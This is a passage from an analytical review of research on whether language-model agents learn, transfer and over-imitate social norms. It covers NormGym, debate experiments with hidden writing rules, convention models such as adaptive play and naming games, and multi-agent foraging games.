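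Scores on some types of norm changed more than the overall scores. On access norms, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 25 to 16 successes out of 36. It passed all of these episodes when told the norm, so harder buildings cannot explain the drop. One possible cause is that some of its beliefs described the café, for example by naming a spot on the floor when the norm was about a door. Opus 5 lost nothing on the same norms. Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest drop was on queues, from 18 to 7 successes out of 48. But the table contains twelve such comparisons for the three models, and one or two large changes could occur by chance.

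Procedure norms are a weak test of transfer between buildings. Eight of the eleven concern only timing, such as moving on even-numbered turns, and don't refer to anything in the room, so an agent that has understood one can apply it unchanged in a new building, such as a library. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did slightly better on procedure norms in unseen layouts than in familiar ones.

Li and colleagues also recruited 50 people to check that the norms are learnable. The human score was 88% both in the café and elsewhere. By family, it was 100% in both settings for access, 67% in both for allocation, 100% in the café and 80% elsewhere for procedure, and 88% in the café and 100% elsewhere for coordination. These figures use the best human performance on each norm, whereas the models' figures are averages. Each person played two of the 25 norms, so an average of four people played each norm,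 and 88% corresponds to 22 of the 25. If each person had only a 41% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four would pass would be 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88%. The human scores show that people can learn most of these norms, but not that a typical person does better than Opus 5.

### Why the RL agent lost more

The RL agent went from 19 successes in the café to 3 elsewhere, a drop too large to put down to chance. This does not necessarily mean that it memorised the norm, because it carries its whole trained network into the test, and everything that network contains about counters, doors and routes comes from the café, where it practised for a million steps per norm. A language model carries over a sentence or two about the norm and interprets the new building with abilities it had before it entered the café.

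In a variation on the experiment, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network without penalties for violations or collisions, so that it only had to run errands. It reached 98.3% of its goals in the café but 34.3% in the unseen layouts. Since the network struggled to navigate new buildings even without a norm to follow, failures there are poor evidence about what a network has learned of the norm.

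The agent trained with penalties may not have learned much to begin with. The network trained without them still had 13 joint successes in the café, presumably because it sometimes took a permitted roundabout route. Penalties raised this to 19, but they also reduced the share of goals the agent reached from 98.3% to 16.0%. The agent now spent more than half its steps waiting, and in a fifth of its café tests it did nothing else. It could avoid a 20-point penalty by waiting, which lost it only 0.1 points per step.

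For a fair comparison, the RL agent would need to learn to run errands in many buildings before it learned the norm in one of them. A drop in joint success would then be better evidence about whether the norm transferred. The experiment shows that a written rule transfers between buildings more easily than a network trained in a single café, but it does not show how either kind of agent represents a norm.

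### When the situation changes the incentives

Moving agents to a new building doesn't change the penalties, but *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) tests a change that also affects what an agent gains by cooperating. Language-model agents play an investment game in groups, some of which include "anchoring agents" that set a cooperative example. In round 11, each agent makes its final decision in a single-shot game. Groups with anchoring agents had cooperated more in earlier rounds, but this mostly did not carry over to the final decision. The language model an agent ran on was the strongest predictor of its final investment. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, because it kept cooperating more after playing under public visibility in a group with 20% anchoring agents.

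The paper interprets this as compliance that depended on the context, not as a lasting change in what the agents value. That may be right, but an agent that understood why the group cooperated might also stop cooperating in a single-shot game, because there are no later rounds in which cooperation could benefit it. In NormGym, the same behaviour is right in both buildings, so a failure there is easier to interpret.

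### What the beliefs are based on

Li and colleagues recorded each model's belief at every one of the 200 steps, collecting 70,000 beliefs across seven models and 50 norms. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored them from 1 for an unrelated rule to 7 for the right rule in different words. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over about the first 50 steps, then levelled off short of the right answer. The models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties, so they still had new evidence to learn from. They seem to have settled too early on a partly wrong belief, or to have made little use of the later evidence.

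The scores come from one of the models under test, so Li and colleagues asked 30 people to check a sample of 300. The raters agreed with about 70% of the scores and disagreed with about 14%. They saw the model's score and its reasons before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The models learned most from their own violations. Their beliefs improved less after they saw another agent receive a penalty, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this norm, and none of these moves was penalised. The model dropped the belief only at step 96, when it was penalised for one of its own moves.

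One of those 173 moves would have been enough to refute the belief if the model had known that NormGym penalises every violation. Even if it had assumed that the group punishes only one violation in ten, the probability of seeing 173 in a row go unpunished would be 0.9¹⁷³, or about one in 80 million. By contrast, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, which had a list of candidate norms to choose from, found most of its norms just by watching others.

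Part of the difference between learning from one's own violations and learning from those of others may come from how Li and colleagues built the agent's memory. When the newcomer breaks the norm, it is told so in the prompt text, and the step is stored with a note that it was penalised. Up to five such steps stay available after they drop out of the ordinary ten-step memory. When another agent breaks the norm, a red X appears in the image for one step, and the text memory keeps that agent's position but not the X. To learn from the event, the model has to notice this small mark and put its meaning into its reasoning or belief before the mark disappears.

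This cannot be the whole explanation. The list of positions reflected the 173 permitted moves, and the model could reason about them at every step. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. Memory of earlier interactions was also not enough in a different setting, where Wynn and colleagues found that a newcomer with only a record of past debates mostly failed to follow the group's norm.

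Language-model agents also have trouble benefiting from others when no norm is involved. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) adapts a tournament in which agents choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and can observe what their peers have found. Results from simple programs without a language model show that this information is useful. But agents running on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, earned about half as much reward per token of text when they could observe peers as when they worked alone. Yet in 93.2% of comparable cases, the option they copied had a higher average payoff than the best one they had found themselves. These results make it less likely that the weakness in NormGym comes only from agents overlooking red marks.

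### Beliefs with too many rules

A model's belief can also contain rules that aren't part of the norm. Li and colleagues split each model's final beliefs into separate rules and used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare them with the real norm. Opus 5's beliefs often contained four or more rules per norm. Of these rules, 43% were spurious, meaning that they added something not in the norm or implied by it, and another 29% repeated general instructions such as avoiding collisions. Only a small fraction were at least partly correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's beliefs contained fewer rules, and 34% of those were correct or partly correct.

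Opus 5 nevertheless had the higher joint success, and the queueing norms show how this can happen. For one of them, Opus 5 had worked out that agents join at the tail of a queue that bends to the left and move up when the cell ahead becomes free. It then added rules that were not part of the norm, saying that agents must leave by a certain route and keep out of the areas around the queue, the doorways and a display. An agent that obeys these extra rules still queues correctly and at worst takes a longer route.

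Joint success rewards this kind of caution. Suppose a newcomer to the building with four doors, where the red ones are banned, concludes that it may use only the right-hand blue door. It has wrongly ruled out the left-hand blue door, but it will still pass every test in which the right-hand one leads where it needs to go, because avoiding a permitted door carries no penalty. The measure therefore detects an agent that permits too much, but it detects one that forbids too much only when the extra bans stop it from finishing its errand.

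The difference matters more for transfer than it does in the café. Rules about zones or regions made up 41% of Opus 5's spurious rules. An invented ban on the area beside a counter may have no effect in one layout but block the only route in another. Opus 5's results show no sign that this happened often, since it reached slightly more of its goals in the unseen layouts. A test that requires agents to use everything the norm permits would show more directly whether they have learned its limits.

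### A standard for learning new norms

So far, the norm has stayed the same while the building changed, but an agent that moves between groups also has to work out new norms. This ability needs its own measure, and *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes one. It describes the normative environment that an agent enters as θ = (C, σ, π\*). C is the classification of actions as permitted or not, σ describes how agents respond to violations, and π\* is how everyone behaves while the norm is in force. The newcomer doesn't know θ but has beliefs about it, which it updates as it goes along.

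The groups that an agent might join follow a probability distribution μ. An agent is ε-normatively competent with respect to μ if it does almost as well as an agent that knows θ, with a shortfall of at most ε. With an average over the possible groups, this becomes

E[V\*(θ) − V(θ)] ≤ ε, with θ drawn from μ,

where V(θ) is the total reward that the newcomer can expect in environment θ, and V\*(θ) is what the informed agent can expect. A smaller ε means greater competence. Rewards include the cost of sanctions, so penalties that the newcomer incurs while it is still learning count against it.

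According to the essay, ε cannot fall below a certain value when an agent can discover a rule only by violating it and taking the penalty. In NormGym, an agent that needs three violations, at 20 points each, to learn each norm and then behaves perfectly scores 60 points less than an informed agent in every group it joins. An agent that can learn the norm by watching others may avoid this loss entirely. Because the models make weak use of other agents' behaviour, they lose points even when they eventually find the norm.

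NormGym's main scores come from tests run after learning, so they leave out any losses agents incur while learning. The comparison closest to the formal standard is between GPT-5.6 Sol with and without knowledge of the norm. In the café, joint success was 46.7 points lower without that knowledge.

The essay separates competence from compliance, which means following the group's classification even when a violation would probably go unpunished. A highly competent agent could still break norms when it expects no sanction. The essay measures compliance by sanction regret, the number of sanctionable acts an agent commits beyond those that occur when everyone follows π\*. NormGym cannot separate the two properties, because a sanction follows every violation.

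Competence is relative to μ. An agent that had memorised all 50 NormGym norms could score well on them just by recognising which one was in force, but it might still fail in a group whose norm was not among the 50. To test whether an agent has learned how to learn norms, researchers have to keep some norms out of its training.

### Training on some norms and testing on others

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small open model that had no joint successes before training, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17 in the café. The four training tasks were picking the norm from a list after reading a history of interactions, choosing the best permitted move, judging whether another agent's proposed move breaks the norm, and a combination of choosing and judging moves.

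For each example, the model gives four answers, and each receives a reward. An answer's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other three, and training makes an answer more likely to the extent that its score is positive. If one answer is right and earns 1 point while the rest earn nothing, the right one scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1/3.

The training worked on the tasks themselves, even with held-out norms, but much less of it reached the full test. All figures are percentages.

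| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Pick the norm | 16.6 / 47.0 | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| Choose a move | 26.0 / 55.7 | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| Judge a move | 53.4 / 79.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Choose and judge | 39.7 / 70.2 | 13.7 | 44.1 |

The 13.7% success rate is 7 successes in 51 episodes (17 norms with three episodes each), and a 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 7% to 26%. The rate probably did improve from zero, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain, and 13.7% is the best result of four training methods.

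Practice in judging other agents seems to have done more than make the model better at errands, since training on moves alone raised the share of goals reached almost as much but produced only one joint success. The reason judging alone had no effect is less clear. The other models first learned to imitate successful episodes on the training norms. The model trained only to judge did not, so it may have lacked the skills to use what it had learned about violations.

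After training, the model picked the right held-out norm from a list in 47.0% of cases, but it succeeded in only 3.9% of episodes in the full test. In the training task, it reads a history and chooses between finished descriptions, while in the full test it is a newcomer that has to gather the evidence, put the norm into words and plan a route that respects it. Whichever task it had trained on, its beliefs still hardly changed after it saw what other agents did or were punished for.

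Even the seven successes are evidence of a fairly narrow skill. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each family and tested it on held-out norms from the same family. For example, the access norms used in training included bans on the left and bottom doors, and the held-out ones included a ban on the right door. A model that has learned to expect a ban on some door only has to find out which door it is. This is what competence over μ requires within one family, and training has already taught the model much of the norm. Training on doors and seats and then testing on queues would show whether the model can also learn a norm whose form is new to it.

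## Do agents infer the enforced rule or copy what they see?

A newcomer that copies the established members will rarely break their norm, because they rarely break it themselves. Counting violations alone therefore can't distinguish copying from inferring the rule.

Researchers can tell whether an agent infers the enforced rule or copies what it sees by giving the background agents a habit that nobody enforces. Suppose most people in the building with four doors also pause before going through a door, but nobody penalises those who don't. An agent that copies the group will avoid the red doors and pause at the blue ones. An agent that learns from sanctions will also avoid the red doors, but it can stop pausing once it sees that others skip the pause without penalty.

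### A debate with a hidden entry rule

Wynn and colleagues built such a test around group debates. Three language-model agents discuss 50 hard multiple-choice questions, with three rounds per question. Two of them run on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, know the group's norm and follow it. The third, a newcomer, runs on Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, and is not told the norm. In every round the newcomer takes part in, the program checks whether its latest message follows the norm. If it does, the newcomer receives the others' answers and reasoning, which help it to answer correctly. Otherwise, it receives only "No response."

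The newcomer either watches the other two debate or takes part, and the probability that it watches falls from 1 at the start to 0 by the last question. The other two do not refuse each other, so the newcomer cannot learn from sanctions on anyone else.

All 48 norms are about how to write a message. One requires the word "true" exactly twice, another requires fewer than 30 words, and another replaces "and" with "drendal". Training is unlikely to help a model with "drendal", but language models often use a greeting, a numbered step or at least three paragraphs anyway, so a newcomer could accidentally satisfy the norms that require these.

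### Memory alone and four modules

In the simplest version, the newcomer's instructions include a record of its last ten debates. This newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy stayed below 30% even with help from a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It may never have looked for a rule, since its instructions don't mention norms. They tell it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others won't engage, which a model could take as advice to be more polite.

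Wynn and colleagues then added a module, a separate language model that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They compared four designs.

| Module | What it works from | What its instructions ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Transcripts of the group's debates | Make the draft consistent with the patterns in the transcripts |
| Infer then edit | Transcripts of the group's debates | Sum up the group's criteria in a sentence or two, then edit the draft to fit |
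| Contrastive | The group's debates and the newcomer's refused messages | Find the smallest rule that explains the difference, then edit |
| Theory of mind | The group's messages, the newcomer's messages and earlier beliefs | Estimate what each member believes the norm to be, settle on a rule, then edit |

Direct editing had the highest average norm-following rate, 61%, although it never puts a rule into words. When a rule was inferred first, the results depended heavily on the model. The rate was 63% with Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model from Google, but 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Across all four modules, Gemma 4 31B averaged about 69%, and the other two about 35% each. These rates cover whole runs, including the early debates in which the newcomer had seen very little, so they understate how well it had learned the norms by the end.

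Compliance also varied with the type of norm. Newcomers followed norms that only required a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, 61% of the time, compared with 17% for norms that required an exact count. Some differences are hard to explain if newcomers understood the rule. With direct editing by Qwen3 8B, for example, the newcomer opened its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when the norm required that. The two rules have the same form, so an agent that understood one should be able to follow the other.

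Some of the modules' instructions also made norms harder to infer or follow. The contrastive module's editing step asks for plain text without special characters, yet 16 of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. The theory-of-mind module is told to ignore differences in length, which hides the norms that limit a message to 30 or 50 words. Low scores on such norms are weak evidence of how well a model can infer rules. Even so, in a smaller comparison of only six norms, theory of mind reached 20.0% with Qwen3 8B, against 2.1% for inferring then editing. The standard error of the higher figure was about 15 points.

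### Copying the norm and the habits together

In their main test of copying, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents extra, unenforced habits from the same list of writing rules. They counted over-imitation whenever the newcomer copied at least one of these habits, whether or not it also followed the norm.

Combinations of module and model that followed the norm more closely also over-imitated more. Many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which account for sanctions, still copied habits, though somewhat less.

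These results need careful interpretation. In direct editing, the model is instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, so it is following instructions when it copies habits. The measure also makes copying look more common than following the norm, because any one of several habits counts. If a newcomer follows the norm in 60% of its messages and copies each of three habits independently in 40% of them, it will copy at least one habit in about 78% of its messages (1 − 0.6³), even though it follows the norm more often than it copies any single habit. A model that is good at working a required symbol into a text will also be good at working in an unnecessary one, so some link between norm-following and over-imitation is expected.

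The rules the modules wrote down are stronger evidence. In one group, the norm required a lightning bolt, while the habits were a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The theory-of-mind module's rule required all four in every message. Its instructions were to look for whatever appeared in every background agent's message, which should have excluded a habit that only one of them had. In another case, the norm required a star, but the contrastive module's rule mentioned only "velmish". Copying was not generally lower where the descriptions of the norm were more accurate.

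The messages the newcomer tried determine what it could have learned from them. Here the lightning bolt is the norm and the star is a habit.

| Newcomer's message contains | Reply | What the reply shows about the star |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning bolt and star | Answer | Nothing, since the group may or may not require it |
| Lightning bolt only | Answer | The group does not require it |
| Star only | "No response." | It is not enough to gain entry |
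| Neither | "No response." | Nothing |

Only the second message shows that the newcomer can leave out the star. A newcomer that always copies both symbols gets an answer each time, so it never learns that the star is optional. The contrastive module can have the same problem. If the refused messages contain neither symbol and the group's messages often contain both, the comparison makes both the star and the lightning bolt look necessary. Members who don't use the star provide evidence that it is optional, but the module has to detect its absence from their messages.

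### When copying is expensive

Copying the star may also be a sensible precaution. Let q be the newcomer's estimate of the probability that the group requires the star, v the value of one round of the others' reasoning, and k the effort of adding the star. In a single round, adding the star is worthwhile if qv is greater than k. Adding it takes almost no effort, so even a small suspicion that the group requires it is reason enough to include it.

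Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying difficult. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter from A to Z, and setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit.

A newcomer in this position has good reason to experiment. Suppose q is 0.2 and the habit lowers the newcomer's payoff by 0.1v in every round. If the newcomer otherwise follows the norm, leaving the habit out once has an expected loss of 0.2v. If the group turns out not to require the habit (probability 0.8), the newcomer gains 0.1v in each later round by dropping it, which gives an expected gain of 8v over 100 rounds. However, none of the modules' instructions include such an experiment, so the newcomer would have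 to try it by chance or unprompted.

Performance fell steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models copy indiscriminately. On this account, the newcomer uses so many words on sonnets and numbered steps that it has too few left to follow the norm or answer the question.

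The drop fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The fall in accuracy is not separate evidence, because a newcomer that stops following the norm also loses access to the reasoning that had improved its answers. The word limit could cause difficulties even for an agent that copies nothing. The newcomer's usual instructions already ask for fewer than 200 words, but the module decides the final form of each message, and its usual instructions contain no such limit. If the module shortens a draft to fit the limit, it might cut the symbol that the norm requires.

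The longer habits could also make the norm harder to notice. A newcomer that overlooks a lightning bolt in a transcript full of sonnets and numbered lists will break the norm without copying anything.

Wynn and colleagues point out that the combinations that had over-imitated most also had the largest drops in norm-following. Most of these had followed the norm most often, so their rates could fall further, whereas a newcomer that follows the norm 6% of the time can fall by at most 6 percentage points.

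Wynn and colleagues infer continued copying from the drop in norm-following, but they don't report how often the newcomers still wrote sonnets under the limit, which would be the most direct evidence. A comparison group with the limit but no habits would also help. If norm-following halved in that group too, copying would not be needed to explain the result.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol seemed less distracted

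A test in NormGym had more favourable results. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in every episode and gave all the background agents a harmless habit. The agents all left by the same door if the norm was about procedure, such as when to move, and waited one step after every move if it was about access or allocating something scarce. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm.

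The model did worse on the other two, each of which banned a door. When the bottom door was banned, it inferred from the pauses that agents were queueing and giving way to one another, and it missed the ban. The pauses led it to the wrong rule, even though it did not treat pausing itself as the norm.

The two studies measure different things. If GPT-5.6 Sol had paused after every move in NormGym, it could still have had a perfect score, because waiting broke none of the norms in question and had very little downside. Wynn and colleagues would have counted the same behaviour as over-imitation. Li and colleagues report whether the model succeeded and which rules it stated, but not how often it paused. Copying the other habit could make the model fail the errand, because for procedure norms the errand specifies the exit. NormGym's test therefore shows that the model seldom followed a habit instead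 of a norm it could learn, but not that it refrained from copying.

GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger than the models behind the modules, which may well have helped. But in the debates, the models that followed norms better also copied more, so a more capable model is not necessarily more selective. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debates would help separate the effect of the model from that of the setting.

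NormGym's visible sanctions are also easier to trace to their cause than the debate group's silence, because each one follows a single step rather than a whole message of up to 200 words. A newcomer in NormGym that moves twice in a row without a penalty has learned that it need not pause, and 200 steps give it many chances to do so. NormGym's test was harder in one respect, because every background agent had the habit. A newcomer could not find a member without it and conclude that it wasn't required, as it could in the debates.

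GPT-5.6 Sol had already learned these eight norms well, and none of them was about queues. The habit may do more damage where the model is less sure of the norm, so the results may understate its effect. They may also overstate it, because a perfect score rests on only six episodes per norm. If the model's true success rate on these norms were 95% and the episodes were independent, it would repeat a perfect score on any one norm with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. About two of the eight norms would then be expected to fall short of a perfect score even without the habit. The belief about queueing suggests, however, that the habit contributed to at least one of the failures.

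### Children copy too

The term over-imitation comes from developmental psychology. *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines it as copying actions that are visibly unnecessary for reaching the goal. In the first such experiment, which Horner and Whiten published in 2005, an experimenter showed three- and four-year-old children and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included some unnecessary steps. When the box was opaque, both groups tended to copy everything. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the steps that visibly did nothing, but the children still copied them.

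By this definition, an agent that writes "drendal" for "and" is over-imitating, because the word doesn't help answer an exam question. But Wynn and colleagues use the term only for copying unenforced habits. A child who taps a box for no practical reason may believe that one is supposed to tap it, and would be right in a group with an arbitrary norm about tapping.

*Rational over-imitation* (Keupp and colleagues, 2016) found that preschoolers copy irrelevant actions selectively, and do so less when copying has a material cost. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with their own agents, which did worse under a cost instead of becoming more selective. The comparison is uneven, because the experiments with children measure how often they copy, while the evidence for the agents is a drop in accuracy and norm-following. A child facing a transparent box can also see which steps are useless, whereas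 the newcomer has to infer this from other agents' messages and replies.

The setting of an experiment can also encourage copying. Hoehl and colleagues point out that children may copy more faithfully in an experiment because they want to do well or show that they were paying attention. The encouragement is even clearer for the direct-edit module, which is instructed to copy.

The studies of children don't provide a fixed standard either. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, argue that differences in tasks, rewards and scoring make it hard to draw general conclusions from these studies. With yes-or-no scoring, for example, a child who sees three taps and gives one or five still counts as having copied the action. The debates are stricter, since a newcomer that writes the word "true" three times gets no answer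 if the norm requires it exactly twice.

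## Does a record of past behaviour help a norm transfer?

A record is any information about past actions, outcomes and sanctions that an agent can consult. For the newcomer in NormGym, the record is its memory of the last ten steps. A visitor who asks a colleague which door people normally use is also consulting a record. What an agent can learn depends on what the record contains. In the building with a ban on red doors, the entries might look like this:

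| What the record holds | Example | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | The newcomer took the left red door and lost points | Whether the colour, the side or that particular door mattered |
| Others' actions | Forty people came in through blue doors | Whether a norm kept them from the red doors or the red doors lead nowhere useful |
| Sanctions on anyone | Two people incurred penalties at different red doors | Whether those doors share some other feature |
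| Rulings by an authority | The caretaker announced that nobody may use red doors | Whether the group enforces what the caretaker announces |

Most studies of records measure whether a group agrees sooner, or whether agents do better in the place where they collected the record. Neither measure shows whether the agents would behave correctly somewhere new.

### Acting on a sample of precedents

The standard account of how precedent produces agreement is adaptive play, from Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). A large population plays the same game repeatedly, with different players each time. The last m plays form the record. Before choosing, each player looks at a random sample of k of them and picks the action that would do best if its partner behaved like the players in the sample.

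Suppose people entering a building meet people leaving it in a narrow corridor. They pass easily if both keep right or both keep left. Each person knows what happened in three of the last six encounters, so m is 6 and k is 3. If the people coming the other way kept right in four of the six, there are 20 possible samples of three, and 16 of them contain at least two encounters in which they kept right. The next person therefore keeps right with probability 0.8, although those coming the other way did so in only two-thirds of the six encounters.

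The majority grows in this way until it becomes permanent. Once at most one of the last six people in each direction kept left, most people in any sample of three kept right, so everyone keeps right. The last exceptions drop out of the record within six encounters, after which nothing in it could lead anyone to keep left.

Young also allows occasional mistakes. If two of the last six people kept left by mistake, someone coming the other way has a 0.2 probability of drawing both and therefore keeping left as well. A run of such accidents can move the whole group to the other side, but this takes longer when mistakes are rarer.

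Seeing the whole record can be a disadvantage. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, gives the example of two players who do well only if one yields and the other does not. If their choices have matched in every past encounter and both consult the full record, they see the same evidence, make the same choice again and keep failing indefinitely. If they see different samples of the record, they can choose differently.

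A larger sample makes a player harder to sway. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, describes an experiment by Gallo in which people bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units. Each buyer saw eight of the seller's past demands in one network, while five of the six buyers saw only two in another. Buyers' average demands were about 10% higher in the first network, as the theory predicts, because a few high demands from the seller are enough to discourage a buyer who sees only two.

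Adaptive play explains one kind of transfer. The record belongs to the population, so someone who has never used the corridor can consult it as well as anyone else, and the convention can outlast everyone who started it. But the model doesn't cover a staircase that nobody has used yet. Every play in the model is a play of the same game, so the rule does not specify which plays to count when the setting is new. A newcomer who counts only what people did on the stairs has an empty sample, while one who also counts the corridor has a sample that favours the right-hand side.

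Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, treats analogy as a separate influence, through which precedents can pass from one domain to another. For example, courts extended laws about persons to corporations. The article's model of how local practices grow into norms leaves analogy out.

### Longer memory in naming games

Language-model agents behave much like Young's players when they have to agree on a name. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents in a network where each had three neighbours. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. In every round, two neighbours each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could consult its last 2, 5 or 10 encounters, seeing what it and its partner had chosen and whether the choices had matched.

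Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested eight networks. Four were decentralised, with short paths between agents, and four were centralised, with longer paths and more clustering. They ran each combination of network and memory 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each.

| Network | Matches in the last 50 rounds, memory of 2 | Same, memory of 10 | Rounds to settle, memory of 2 | Same, memory of 10 |
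|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 99.6% | 85.2% | 419 | 615 |
| Centralised | 94.2% | 89.1% | 926 | 190 |

Longer memory reduced agreement in both kinds of network. A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, even if that level is three or four, so the fall in settling time from 926 rounds to 190 does not mean that the networks agreed sooner. With a memory of ten, centralised networks settled quickly into groups that used different letters.

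The agents' choices fitted a rule called fictitious play, which is adaptive play with the agent's own recent encounters in place of a sample from the population. If a share b of remembered partners chose a letter, choosing it has an expected payoff of

100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50,

so the agent picks the letter that its partners have used most. Suppose an agent remembers only P and all its neighbours change to Q. Under this rule, an agent with a memory of two prefers Q after two encounters, while one with a memory of ten needs six. The good fit is less of a discovery than it seems, because the instructions told the agents to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed.

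Agents that linked different parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents did, and the gap was larger with a memory of five or ten than with a memory of two. One reason may be that the entries in an agent's record do not identify the partner. An agent between a group that uses P and a group that uses Q therefore cannot learn to use P with one neighbour and Q with another, however long its memory is.

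Long records also slow down change in much simpler agents. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents that adopt whatever most of their neighbours have done over the current step and the previous M steps. A committed minority moves among them and never changes its behaviour. With no memory, a minority could convert half the population in about 200 steps, but one of similar size needed about 5,000 when the other agents remembered ten steps. The memory that helps preserve a convention would also make an agent slower to adapt after moving to a group with a different one.

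Both studies measure how quickly and completely a group agrees. The agents face the same choice in every round, so the results cannot show whether a longer record helps them with a new choice.

### Five trials under one hidden rule

In the naming games, agents only had to find out what others were doing. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents an environment with its own rules to discover. In one of their two games, OpenCleanup, five agents eat apples that grow only while a river is clean enough. To clean it, an agent picks up two tools in a certain order. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs have an effect, each on waste of a particular colour or shade, so there are 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. The rules and map stay the same for five trials of 400 steps each.

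Each agent has two kinds of memory. The simulation keeps an objective record of what the agent's own tool pairs have done, along with a summary of each finished trial that includes what the agent saw others do. The agent also writes notes about how to play, and after each trial it condenses them into a short list of lessons. The map, the rules and both kinds of memory carry over to the next trial, but the river becomes dirty again.

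The agents started much faster from trial 2 onwards. In each table cell, the first figure is for trial 1 and the second is the average for trials 2 to 5.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent exploring | 31% / 1% | 30% / 3% | 22% / 1% |
| Step of the team's first cleared cell | 21 / 16 | 58 / 11 | 68 / 24 |
| Step of the team's first apple | 157 / 47 | 145 / 74 | 209 / 179 |
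| Cells cleared or lightened in the first 50 steps | 7 / 37 | 6 / 18 | 4 / 15 |

The agents learned nearly all their tool pairs in the first two trials. Almost every model also earned more in the second trial than in the first, but for several of them the gain then shrank, partly because of what the agents had recorded about each other. An agent running on GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, noted after a good trial that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and two other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Opus 5.5 teams also left more of the work to fewer agents, but they kept the river almost as clean and their earnings held up, which looks more like a division of labour.

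Agents also did not always act on the rules they knew. In the other game, OpenHarvest, the points for an apple depend on its colour and ripeness. By the end, GPT-6 Sol's agents knew 78% of these values and Opus 5.5's knew 76%. Yet Opus 5.5's agents ate 72% of their apples at the stage worth the most points, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Sol's. Apples regrow only near other apples, and every team eventually stripped the orchard bare. Opus 5.5's orchards lasted longest in the second trial. They ran out sooner in later trials, when its agents had concluded that others would take whatever they left.

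These are improvements on the same map under the same rules. Guo and colleagues use a new map and new rules in each episode, but the record lasts only one episode, so no agent takes what it has learned to another map. They also ran no comparison without the record or without the notes, so we can't tell how much either contributed. The hidden rules are also facts about tools and apples rather than norms, since an agent that picks up the wrong pair fails to clean anything but meets no disapproval.

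Some of what the agents stored could still transfer. One GPT-6 Sol agent's objective record showed that tool 0 followed by tool 3 turns dark green waste into a lighter green, which would hold on any map with the same rules. The agent also wrote itself a note to stand at row 2, column 3 and face south to see the orchard, which is useless on any other map. A sixth trial on a new map with the old rules would show how much each kind of memory helps there. The objective record's advantage comes from the researchers rather than the agent, because they decided in advance to sort its entries by tool and colour, not by place.

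### Learning whose rulings count

A ruling can cover a case that nobody has met. If the caretaker announces a ban on red doors, the newcomer knows what to do at every red door in the building, provided the group enforces the caretaker's announcements. *Normative Modules* describes an agent that learns which authority a group follows.

The setting is a farming community where agents can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. Chieftains, the community's institutions, announce which fruit everyone should harvest, and members criticise those who harvest the wrong one. When the newcomer considers an action, its module prompts a language model to judge whether the community would criticise the action and whether a given chieftain would. The module then uses the weighted majority algorithm (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1994) to give more weight to chieftains whose rulings match the community's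 reactions.

Suppose there are three chieftains with a weight of 1 each. Ophilia calls for apples and the other two call for bananas. Ophilia's ruling implies that the community will criticise anyone who harvests bananas, while the other two rulings imply that it will not. The newcomer goes with the weighted majority, 2 against 1, harvests bananas and receives criticism. The algorithm now reduces the weight w of each chieftain whose ruling pointed the wrong way:

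w ← βw,

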